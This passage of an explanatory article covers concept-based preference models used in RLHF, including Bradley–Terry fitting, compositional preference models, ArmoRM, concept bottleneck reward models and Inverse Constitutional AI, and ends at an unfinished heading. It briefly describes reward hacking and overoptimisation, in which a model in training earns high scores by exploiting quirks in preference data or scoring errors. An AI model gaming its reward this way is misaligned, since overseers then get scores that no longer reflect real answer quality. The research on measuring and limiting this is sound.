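# Preference models built on human-readable concepts, and whether they transfer to new domains

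## What is a preference model built on concepts?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options a person will prefer. It gives each option a score, and the person is more likely to choose the option with the higher score. In most current research, the options are two answers that a language model has written to the same request. AI developers collect people's choices between such answers, fit a preference model to those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the preference model used in it is usually called a "reward model".

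Most preference models compute an answer's score from thousands of numbers inside a neural network, none of which has a stated meaning. Some instead use a short list of concepts. A concept here is a named property, such as clarity or factual accuracy, with a definition that a person can read and use to judge an answer. The model scores an answer on each concept and combines the scores, giving some concepts more weight than others. Researchers who build such models hope people will be able to inspect and correct them. Many also hope the models will keep predicting preferences well in a new domain, meaning a different kind of material or task, such as legal questions after training on recipes.

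### Learning from paired choices

A person who has tasted forty wines would struggle to rank them all, but can usually say which of two she liked better. Preference models learn from judgements of this easier kind. The standard way to turn them into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that the chance of A winning against B is A's share of their combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If we write each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

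P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3 is neither good nor bad without another score to compare it with.

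To fit the model, a developer computes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each recorded choice. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave that choice a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over the dataset.

A recorded choice shows which answer won but not why. Options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is generally unclear which difference deserves credit for the choice, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) observe in *From Weights to Words*. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one consequence. If most of the winning answers in a dataset happen to be detailed or polite, training may raise the weight of detail and politeness for all requests, including those where neither is relevant. The differences a model can credit depend on what goes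 into r.

### Three kinds of input

The default reward model starts from a language model. A small final layer converts the network's hidden state at the end of the answer, which is a long list of numbers, into one score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes this as r = h·W, where h is the hidden state and W is a list of weights of the same length. Even a dense preference model (one that computes on a network's unnamed internal features) is therefore a weighted sum at its last step. It is hard to interpret because the coordinates have no names, so an inspector can't judge whether a weight of 0.03 on coordinate 1,742 is reasonable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also attributes reward hacking to these dense features. In reward hacking, a language model in training earns high scores by exploiting accidental correlations in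 the preference data.

Surface features are quantities that a simple program can count. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four of them (length, headers, bold text and lists) to the Bradley–Terry regression behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. Each feature was measured as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 500 words against 520 counts as nearly a tie and 20 against 40 as a large gap. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the other three had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A feature's weight therefore depends partly on which other features are in the model, and the same is true when the inputs are concepts. Arena's *FAQ* still gives the ease of adding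 such features as one reason for ranking by Bradley–Terry.

A coefficient for length is easy to read but harder to interpret, because a longer answer may win for its padding or for its extra explanation. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and could not separate the two effects.

Named concepts are closer to the reasons people give for their choices, but no program can count them. A concept scorer, often a language model with written instructions, has to judge how strongly an answer shows each concept. For example, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) includes a scale for how thoroughly an answer explains. An answer with significant gaps in its reasoning scores below 2, one with clear steps and relevant examples scores between 3 and 3.9, and only one that also anticipates the reader's confusion scores a 4. A reader can apply the scale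 to an answer and dispute the result.

Researchers can write the list of concepts, called the concept set, in advance. They can also have a language model propose concepts after comparing chosen and rejected answers, or look for them inside a network with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses the network's activity as a small number of active features that people can try to name.

### The weighted sum, with an example

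Most concept-based preference models share one form:

r = w·c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

Here c is the list of an option's scores on K concepts, and w is the list of weights that determine how much each concept counts. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives P(A over B) = σ(w·(c(A) − c(B))). This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences in concept scores, and *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) fits its models this way.

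Take a model with two concepts. Clarity has a weight of 0.5 and factuality a weight of 0.1. Response A is one point clearer than response B and one point less factual. The difference in score is

0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.4

and σ(0.4) is 0.60, so the model predicts that A will win about six times in ten. The reason is visible in the arithmetic: clarity counts five times as much as factuality. An inspector who thinks that wrong can say so, and can change it. With the factuality weight at 0.6 the difference becomes −0.1, and A's probability falls to 0.48.

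Weights can be compared only if the concept scores use comparable scales. A weight of 0.1 on a hundred-point scale can matter far more than a weight of 0.5 on a four-point scale. Go and colleagues therefore rescale each concept's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before fitting the model.

The weights can differ between requests. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use one function to score the answer on ten concepts and another to set the ten weights from the request alone. Safety could then count heavily for a question about medicines and hardly at all for a request for a limerick. The drawback is that an inspector has no single list of weights to read, because each request produces its own.

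### Concept bottleneck models

The design comes from image recognition. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the older idea of predicting concepts first and then deciding from those concepts alone. The model is f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept values and f turns those values into a decision. One of their models graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays by first predicting ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird by first predicting 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

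The word "bottleneck" refers to the restriction that f never receives the image, which makes correction possible. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the picture, she can change that one value and the grade will update. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the x-rays, replacing two concept values with the true ones cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. Adding a direct connection from image to decision would weaken this control, because the connection might carry the same information as the concept being corrected.

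The restriction reduced accuracy less than earlier work had suggested. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did as well as a standard network or slightly better, with errors of 0.418 to 0.435 against 0.441. On the birds they did worse, misidentifying 20 to 24 per cent of the photographs against 17.5 per cent. The training method also affected whether the concepts kept their meaning. The team could train g and f separately or together. In one version trained together with little emphasis on the concepts, the concept values drifted from the meanings of their names, and replacing them with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

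Laguna and colleagues applied this design to reward models. Their ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. A language model, GPT-4o, labelled the training data by judging which of two answers was better on each concept. Some of the concepts overlap. For example, an untruthful answer is seldom correct. When two concepts rise and fall together, choices between pairs of answers provide little evidence about how to divide the weight between them.

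Bottleneck models of images and of preferences differ in a way that affects transfer. Radiologists define the grade of an arthritic knee partly by its bone spurs, so experts largely agree on how spurs affect the grade. There is no similar definition of a good answer that settles how much clarity should count.

### What can transfer, and how each part can fail

Suppose a developer fits a concept-based model to choices between answers about cooking and then applies it to answers about law. The model has three parts that may or may not transfer: the concept set, the concept scorer and the concept weights.

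The concept set fails if people in the new domain choose based on something the list leaves out. For example, readers of legal answers may care a lot about whether an answer names the jurisdiction it applies to, which no list made for recipes would include. Two answers that tie on every listed concept get the same score, so the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, even if nearly everyone prefers the one that names the jurisdiction. Changing the weights cannot fix this, so someone has to add the missing concept to the list.

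The concept scorer fails when its scores stop matching the ratings a careful reader would give. A scorer that detects an impossible oven temperature may miss an invented court case. Suppose factuality has a weight of 0.8 and clarity still has a weight of 0.5. Response A, which is clearer but less factual, should trail by 0.3 and have a 0.43 probability of being preferred. If the scorer misses A's factual error and scores the two responses equally on factuality, A leads by 0.5 and its probability rises to 0.62. The model then predicts the wrong winner, even though its list of concepts and its weights are right. People can detect this failure by rating the concept themselves on a sample of answers, without collecting any preferences.

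The concept weights fail if the concept list and scores are right but people in the new domain trade the concepts off differently. In the original example, clarity had a weight of 0.5 and factuality 0.1. If these weights are swapped for readers of legal answers, the difference of 0.4 becomes −0.4 and A's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.40, even though the answers and their concept scores are the same. This failure can be identified by refitting only the weights on choices from the new domain, which restores the model's accuracy.

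Researchers commonly report out-of-domain accuracy, the share of choices that a model predicts correctly in a domain it was not trained on. A low score could result from one or more of these failures, so a developer cannot tell from the score which part to fix.

### Arguments for and against transfer

One argument for transfer is that a concept-based model has few numbers to fit. Go and colleagues have 14 coefficients in one experiment and suggest that this makes the model less sensitive to accidents in the choice of training data. Koh and colleagues offer some theory in the same direction. For a simple linear case with plenty of data, they show that the excess error of a bottleneck model, as a fraction of a standard model's, is at most

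((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input dimensions, σ_Y² the noise in the final labels and σ_C² the noise in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions and concept labels that have a tenth of the noise of the final labels, the bound is 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the final ones, it is only about 0.5. The result concerns new examples of the same kind as the training data, so it supports transfer to a new domain only indirectly.

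Another argument is that a list of concepts can exclude cues that track quality in one domain but not in the next. If the better cooking answers happen to be longer, a dense model can learn to reward length and then do the same with legal answers. A model that uses only scores for clarity and factuality cannot, unless length affects those scores. Koh and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of birds. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63 per cent of the shuffled photographs wrong, and the bottleneck models 48 to 50 per cent. Wing colours recur across many species, and so across many backgrounds, which made the background a poor predictor of any single concept. Koh and colleagues would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to bring the same benefit.

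One argument against transfer is that the same word can mean different things in different domains. Clarity in a recipe may mean short steps in the right order, while in a contract it may mean defined terms and no ambiguity. A scorer that learned the first sense will misjudge contracts. Even in the bird experiment, the scorers' error rate rose from about 3 per cent on ordinary photographs to about 7 per cent on the shuffled ones. The species decisions stayed as accurate as they did partly because a robin has the same attributes on grass as against the sky, so the rule for inferring species from attributes stayed correct. In a preference model, that rule is the set of weights on the concepts, and people may well want different things from a recipe and from legal advice.

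In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) use a model in which a concept can have one effect shared across all domains and an additional effect specific to one domain. The larger the domain-specific effects are, the less a developer can rely on the shared weights in a domain where nobody has collected preference data yet.

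## How well do concepts chosen in advance work?

The simplest way to get a list of concepts is for the developer to write it, deciding in advance which properties of an answer should matter. People's choices between answers then determine only how much each property counts. Go and colleagues built preference models of this kind in 2023. Later designs let the weights change with the request, or tried to reduce the work of labelling the concepts. Newer language models have overtaken the ones in these experiments, so the absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons within each experiment are still more useful, because the competing models mostly came from the same generation.

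### Compositional preference models

Go and colleagues call their design a compositional preference model. They wrote 13 concepts: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, repetitiveness, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider the user's individual preferences. The answer's length is a fourteenth input.

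A prompted language model scores each concept separately. For sufficient detail, the prompt contains the conversation and an instruction to rate whether the reply provides enough detail to be helpful, using a single number from 1 ("too little detail") to 10 ("very detailed"). The scale is reversed for faults, so a 10 for bias means the answer is not biased at all. A higher score should therefore always be better, and a developer would expect every concept to get a positive weight.

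As described earlier, the developer then rescales the scores and fits a logistic regression to the differences between chosen and rejected answers. A penalty on large weights discourages the regression from relying on concepts that add little.

In one of the paper's examples of what an inspector gets, a user asks what can be created with Java programming. One answer explains that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer, and the other is the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 scored both answers, and the weights come from a model fitted to those scores.

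| Concept | Weight | Explanation | "Robots" | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.172 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.422 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.101 |

These five concepts give the explanation a lead of 0.93, which alone would give it a 0.72 probability of winning. Factuality contributes the most, which is odd because people do program robots in Java, and the one-word answer is unhelpful rather than false. GPT-3.5 may have marked it down on factuality because it was a poor answer overall. A dense preference model would have picked the same winner without giving anyone a reason to suspect this.

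### Best-of-n selection

A preference model that predicts ordinary choices well can still be a poor guide when a system searches for answers that the model scores highly. Go and colleagues tested this with best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to the same request and the preference model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the search more extensive and increases the chance that the winning answer was chosen because of a scoring error. Researchers use this method as a substitute for reinforcement learning because it requires no further training of the language model. The usual measure of how far selection moves the answers from the language model's normal output is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for n = 1, about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 4.5 for n = 256.

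Go and colleagues drew 20,000 preference examples from each of two collections. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) contains Reddit posts with pairs of replies. They built one concept-based model with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and another with Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a dense preference model based on Flan-T5-XL. A smaller Flan-T5 wrote 256 answers to each of 100 test requests. The GPT-3.5 version was expensive to run, so they tested it only up to n = 16 answers per request.

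To measure stability, they trained two copies of each design on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. Copy A chose the answer it scored highest out of n, and copy B then scored the same answer. If both copies have learned the same preferences, their scores should be similar. If copy A has learned a quirk of its own training pairs, it will tend to choose answers that exploit the quirk, and copy B will score them lower. As n increased, the gap between the two copies' scores grew much more for the dense design than for the concept-based one. In a separate run with smaller training sets, the concept-based copies agreed well once each had more than about 500 pairs, while the dense copies agreed poorly, especially when data were scarce.

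Stability is necessary but not sufficient, since two copies can share the same mistake. Go and colleagues therefore also tested for overoptimisation, where selecting harder for a preference model's score stops improving the true quality of the answers. Testing for this requires a measure of true quality, and collecting human judgements for every value of n would be expensive. They instead used a "gold model", an existing preference model that other developers had trained on much more data. They labelled training pairs with the gold model's choices, fitted each design to those labels, and used the fitted models to select answers. They then checked whether the gold score kept rising along with the score used for selection.

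On HH-RLHF, the rank correlation between a model's own score and the gold score as n grew was 0.926 for the concept-based model with Flan-T5 and 0.665 for the dense model. On SHP, it was 0.928 for the concept-based model and 0.057 for the dense model, so selecting from more samples with the dense model had almost no consistent effect on the gold score. The GPT-3.5 version of the concept-based model reached 0.997 on HH-RLHF and 0.981 on SHP, but its search stopped at n = 16, which left less room for overoptimisation. The gold model is also a neural network, so these figures would not reveal a fault it shares with a fitted model.

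None of these tests measured transfer to a new domain, because Go and colleagues fitted new weights for each dataset and used them only to select answers to requests from that dataset. They did use the same concepts for assistant conversations and Reddit posts, rewriting only the opening lines of the prompts. This is modest evidence that one list of concepts can work for two kinds of material, but it doesn't show how well weights learned on one would work on the other.

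### How much of the gain comes from the concepts?

Go and colleagues also tested whether the selected answers were better. Claude 2, a language model from a different developer than the scorers, compared the answer a preference model selected from 16 with one drawn at random from the same 16. A preference model that selected at random would win half the time.

| Model that selected the answer | HH-RLHF | SHP |
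|---|---|---|
| Concepts scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Concepts scored by Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Dense model on Flan-T5 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The fairest comparison is between the two Flan-T5 models. On HH-RLHF, the concept-based one leads by 0.154, several times the standard error of about 0.03. On SHP, it leads by 0.016, less than the standard error of either figure. The GPT-3.5 model did best on both datasets, but its results come from a single round of selection, while the others are averages of ten. It also used a different scorer, so its lead over the dense model reflects more than the use of concepts.

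A further experiment suggests that the list of concepts explains only part of the advantage over the dense model. When the Flan-T5 model used helpfulness as its only concept, its win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.707. Using the six top inputs gave 0.754, and using all fourteen gave 0.742. These differences are about the size of the standard errors. Helpfulness alone therefore produced about three-quarters of the lead, and it is a broad concept, close to whether the answer is good overall. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset may have been too small to train a good dense model, while a prompted model can draw on everything it learned before. If so, a developer with far more preference data should expect a smaller advantage.

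The wording of the prompts mattered little. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased all the concept descriptions, the win rate was 0.717, within the margin of error of the original. The choice of scorer had a much larger effect on the weights. Two models were fitted to the same human choices, one with scores from GPT-3.5 and the other with scores from Flan-T5. Helpfulness had the largest weight with GPT-3.5, 0.246, but a weight of only 0.037 with Flan-T5. Readability had a weight of 0.184 in one model and −0.120 in the other. Failure to consider context had the largest weight with Flan-T5, 0.420, and one of the smaller weights with GPT-3.5, 0.043.

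Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent apart from a few concepts. Sufficient detail and factuality do come second and third in both lists, but the rank correlation across all fourteen inputs works out at only about 0.27. Most of the concepts are correlated, so a regression can shift weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions. Readability has a negative weight in the Flan-T5 list, probably because it adds nothing once the model has counted ease of understanding, which has a weight of 0.124, and not because people dislike readable answers. A single weight can therefore be misleading even if the model as a whole selects good answers.

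### ArmoRM: trained scores and weights that depend on the request

Asking a language model 13 questions about every answer is slow, and a single set of weights has to cover every kind of request. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a model that computes all its concept scores in one pass through a network and sets the weights separately for each request.

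The concept scores come from absolute ratings, such as a 4 out of 5 for truthfulness. Developers often convert such ratings into choices between two answers before training. This discards information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues kept the ratings, gathering 19 rated properties from eight datasets and rescaling every rating to run from 0 to 1. Five of the properties come from HelpSteer, where about 200 people in the United States rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Others come from datasets about safety and computer code. A few, such as UltraFeedback's overall score, are general grades that don't name a particular quality.

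Wang and colleagues started with an ordinary reward model that several of them had built from Llama-3 8B in earlier work. They left it unchanged and fitted a linear layer that predicts the 19 ratings from the model's final hidden state. Each answer in the combined data has ratings for only some of the properties, so the training loss skips missing ratings. Fitting this layer is a linear regression, which can run on a CPU.

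A second, smaller network called the gate reads the hidden state at the end of the request, before the answer begins, and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while answer B scores 0.4 and 0.9. For a mathematics problem, the gate might put 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, and A would win by 0.75 to 0.45. For a request about mixing household chemicals, it might put 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, and B would win by 0.80 to 0.40 with the same helpfulness and safety scores.

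Ruling out negative weights causes a problem with length. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and a weighted average of scores that all favour long answers will favour them too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. Because the concept is named, the developer can find the unwanted influence and remove it with one line of arithmetic. The correction holds on average for answers like those in UltraFeedback. Where length and quality are related differently, the same λᵢ may remove too much or too little.

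On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge scored 84.2. Nemotron-4 340B, a reward model more than forty times ArmoRM's size, scored 89.3. Compared with the model it was built on, ArmoRM improved most on difficult chat questions, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. Its score on easy chat questions fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

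Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the whole design, including the gate. They did not test a version with fixed weights, so the experiment cannot show how much the gate contributed. They also trained ArmoRM on hundreds of thousands of additional ratings and ten preference datasets, which could account for some or all of the gain. The ten datasets included conversation, safety, mathematics and code, which are mostly the same topics that RewardBench tests. A high RewardBench score is therefore weak evidence that the gate would choose sensible weights in a domain outside its training data.

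### Concept bottleneck reward models

Laguna and colleagues list several objections to ArmoRM. Some of its concepts are near-duplicates. Helpfulness appears twice, and one dataset's correctness is close to another's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept these separate because different judges had rated them using different instructions. The labels are also unevenly spread. If nearly all the safety ratings come from one dataset, the safety score may partly reflect what is typical of that dataset. The underlying network had already been trained on preference data, so it is hard to say what the concept layer added. Finally, Wang and colleagues never tested whether the 19 scores were accurate and reported only how well the combined scores picked the better answer.

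The last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants to inspect the model. If a comparison was decided by the safety score, they need to know that the score measures safety, and RewardBench accuracy cannot establish this.

For their own model, Laguna and colleagues avoided the uneven labels by having GPT-4o judge every pair of answers on all ten concepts, on a scale from 0 (the first answer is clearly better) to 1 (the second is clearly better). The answers came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 requests with four answers each. The model predicts concept scores and preferences together, and the two tasks have equal importance in training. Its weights depend on the request, as ArmoRM's do, but they can be negative.

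The model also represents uncertainty by predicting a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each concept, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. To compare two answers, it subtracts the means and adds the variances. Suppose answer A has a mean clarity of 0.6 with a variance of 0.04, and answer B has a mean of 0.4 with a variance of 0.05. The difference has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3, so the model's estimated probability that A is clearer is about 0.75. If the variances were a hundred times smaller, that probability would be almost 1.

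### Choosing which concept labels to buy

With ten concepts, every pair of answers needs ten labels in addition to the preference itself. Paying people to supply them soon becomes too expensive, so Laguna and colleagues studied active learning, in which the model helps choose the labels it learns from. Labels are bought individually, each covering one concept for one pair, such as which of two answers is more honest. In each round, the system ranks the labels it could request, obtains a batch of them, and retrains.

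The rule that worked best is expected information gain. It favours questions whose answers should tell the model most about its own parameters. The system considers many plausible versions of the model and computes

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

where entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. A prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a prediction of 0.9 has 0.47 bits. (The paper's formula has the two terms in the reverse order, which would make every gain negative or zero. The order here is the standard one.)

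Two cases show why this differs from asking about whatever seems most uncertain. Suppose every version of the model gives a 0.5 probability that answer A is more honest. The average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The answers may be equally honest, in which case the model would learn nothing from a label. Now suppose half the versions give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but each version's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits, and a label would show which versions are wrong.

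Laguna and colleagues compared this rule with three others, using five random starts for each. Expected information gain raised concept accuracy fastest, followed by a rule that combined variance with the concept's influence on the final score. Choosing the questions where the predicted concept difference had the highest variance did not do significantly better than choosing at random, which fits the example above. Preference accuracy stayed about the same whichever rule they used.

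Two models can predict preferences equally well even if one measures its concepts much less accurately. A poorly measured concept can still help prediction if its score carries other useful information, a problem known as leakage. A developer who tracks only preference accuracy will not notice the difference in concept accuracy, and will see no reason to pay for better concept labels. The reason to buy them is that people can't reliably inspect or correct a model unless its concept scores mean what their names suggest.

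Laguna and colleagues did not use human choices, so their experiment does not show whether better concept scores would help to predict them. To keep the final model interpretable, they constructed each preference label as a linear combination of GPT-4o's ten concept labels. The ten concepts therefore contain everything that determines the preference. With real people, a concept missing from the list could limit accuracy however well the model scored the others. The experiment is also a poor test of weights that depend on the request, because if the combination was the same for every request, there was no variation for those weights to capture.

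Laguna and colleagues also caution that an experiment can hide how a method learns if the network that supplies the model's inputs has already learned the concept labels. Their main experiments used LLaMA-2 7B, which predates UltraFeedback. When they switched to Llama-3 8B, which had probably been trained on UltraFeedback, its internal features already correlated strongly with the concept labels, and additional labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that Llama-3 had learned the labels in training. But a newer and more capable network might also represent honesty or coherence better without having been trained on the dataset. Telling the two explanations apart would require answers written after the network's training ended. Until someone runs that test, finding that concept labels are unnecessary on a familiar benchmark does not show that they are unnecessary for new material.

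### What weights that depend on the request gain and cost

Weights that vary with the request should fit people's choices better than a single fixed set, but neither ArmoRM nor the concept bottleneck model came with a measurement of the improvement. The nearest estimate is in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). Its models combine several linear scoring heads, called experts, and a router sets each expert's weight from the request, much as ArmoRM's gate does. The experts start without names and learn what to score from people's choices alone, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one does.

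| Reward model | Accuracy on SHP (%) | Accuracy on Preference-700K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring head | 70.7 | 83.5 |
| Several experts, ordinary training | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Several experts, trained to be readable | 70.2 | 83.8 |

The ordinary mixture gained about two points on SHP and one on Preference-700K, a larger and more varied collection. Flexible weights may account for little of this small gain. On SHP the router spread its weight almost evenly over the experts for every request, with an entropy of 0.996 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. An exactly even average of linear scores is also a linear score, which a single head could produce. The gain may have come from small departures from evenness or from the way the experts were trained together.

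To make the mixture readable, Wang and colleagues added penalties that push the router to use few experts per request and the experts to differ from one another. The entropy fell to 0.157, and the experts matched recognisable subjects. For a question about whether to let crushed garlic stand for ten minutes before cooking, the model put 0.88 of its weight on an expert that mostly handled cooking questions and 0.12 on one that mostly handled academic questions, which is sensible for a question about kitchen chemistry. The penalties also removed most or all of the gain in accuracy. Much of the loss on SHP was in the broad academic and professional categories, where the expert best suited to a request often did not get the largest weight.

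Models with named concepts avoid the work of identifying what each expert represents, but they are still harder to interpret when their weights change from request to request. A compositional preference model applies the same 14 weights to every request. ArmoRM uses a gating network with three hidden layers to produce a separate set of 19 weights for each one. An inspector can check the weights for a thousand requests about medicines and still not know which weights the network will produce for the next. Correcting a fixed weight also changes the model's behaviour predictably across all requests, whereas correcting the gating network means retraining it or overriding it case by case.

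Reading the weights alone can also mislead an inspector, because a concept's effect on a decision is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two answers' scores, as in the last column of the table for the Java question. A concept with a weight of 0.6 has no effect if both answers score the same on it, and one with a weight of 0.1 may decide the matter if the scores differ widely. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for learned experts on the Reddit data, using the examples that best represented each expert by each measure. The expert favoured the same answer as the full model in 78 per cent of the examples picked by weight alone, compared with 93 per cent of those picked by weight times difference. Under either measure, removing the expert changed the model's decision only about 8 per cent of the time, so even a good description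 of one component seldom explains an outcome by itself.

Readable concepts also explain only part of how ArmoRM reaches its score. The list shows how the model combines its 19 scores, but each of those is still a weighted sum over thousands of unnamed coordinates. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, to try to trace the final score back through the network's layers. One method added up each internal component's direct contribution to the score. Another swapped a component's activity between the better and the worse answer and recorded how the score changed. For ArmoRM, the two methods' rankings of components were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.03. The library may be partly responsible, because by default it replaces the gate's changing weights with a plain average of the 19 objectives. But the correlation was no better for a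 conventional reward model with a single score (−0.26), so the gate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Another potential advantage of variable weights is that a developer can refit the gate for a new purpose without changing the concept scores. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* tests this on pairs of answers whose ranking reverses depending on the quality a user asks for, such as scientific rigour or humour. Refitting on 50 examples for each quality raised ArmoRM's average accuracy by only 0.6 points, to 42.9 per cent, but raised that of the readable mixture of learned experts by 25.8 points, to 72.1 per cent. ArmoRM's accuracy did not change on five of the seven qualities, which suggests that the refitting procedure barely moved its weights, so a different procedure might have done better. The list of concepts also limits ArmoRM, which does not have humour among its 19 objectives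 and picked the funnier answer only 14 per cent of the time.

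## Can a language model discover the concepts from people's choices?

A developer who writes the list of concepts can include only the reasons they think of. Neither Go and colleagues' 14 inputs nor Laguna and colleagues' ten concepts mention numbered lists. Yet *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) found that people in one dataset picked the answer with a numbered list in 73 per cent of the comparisons where that criterion applied. A developer might also leave out a reason because it is embarrassing, such as a liking for needlessly long answers.

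Alternatively, a language model can derive the concepts from the choices. It reads a request, two answers and the person's choice, and proposes reasons for that choice. Many of the reasons proposed for different pairs overlap, so the developer merges the duplicates, tests each remaining reason against recorded choices, and keeps those that predict the choices. The testing matters because a language model can usually produce a plausible reason for any choice, including a careless one. Papers on these methods call the resulting concepts principles, criteria or rubrics, and usually state each one as a sentence that a judge can apply to an answer. The judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers.

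### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis and colleagues reverse the process and look for the list that best reproduces choices people have already made. Formally, they want to

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over all lists c of at most n principles,

where p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that judge M makes when it follows list c. Nobody can search every possible list of sentences, so their algorithm approximates the best one in five steps.

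1. **Generating.** A language model sees one pair at a time, with the choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". Two different prompts make the proposals more varied.
2. **Clustering.** An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
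3. **Sampling.** The algorithm picks one principle at random from each group.
4. **Testing.** For every pair, a language model records whether each principle favours the first answer, favours the second, or does not apply.
5. **Filtering.** The algorithm drops principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs or do not help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

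Suppose a principle applies to 200 of 1,000 pairs and predicts people's choices correctly on 130 of them and wrongly on 70, for a net score of 60. A principle that applies to only 50 pairs fails the 10 per cent rule even if it is right every time. The rule guards against principles that fit a few pairs by accident, but it would also remove a concept that is rare but decisive, such as whether a legal answer names its jurisdiction.

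Current language-model judges already agree with most human choices without a list of principles, so it is hard to show that a discovered list adds anything. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 comparisons that four people each judged, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. They extracted principles from 65 reversed pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27 per cent of the time without the list and 66 per cent with it. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 34 and 61 per cent. The list clearly carried information about the choices, but not all of it, since reversing GPT-4o's verdicts without the list would have scored about 73 per cent on the smaller test. On the original labels, the list barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy.

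When Findeis and colleagues removed one step of their method at a time, the results worsened most without testing and filtering. Even after testing, the principles are only known to correlate with people's choices. People may have chosen for other reasons, and a quite different list of principles might predict their choices equally well.

### Auto-Rubric: checking each criterion, then compressing the pool

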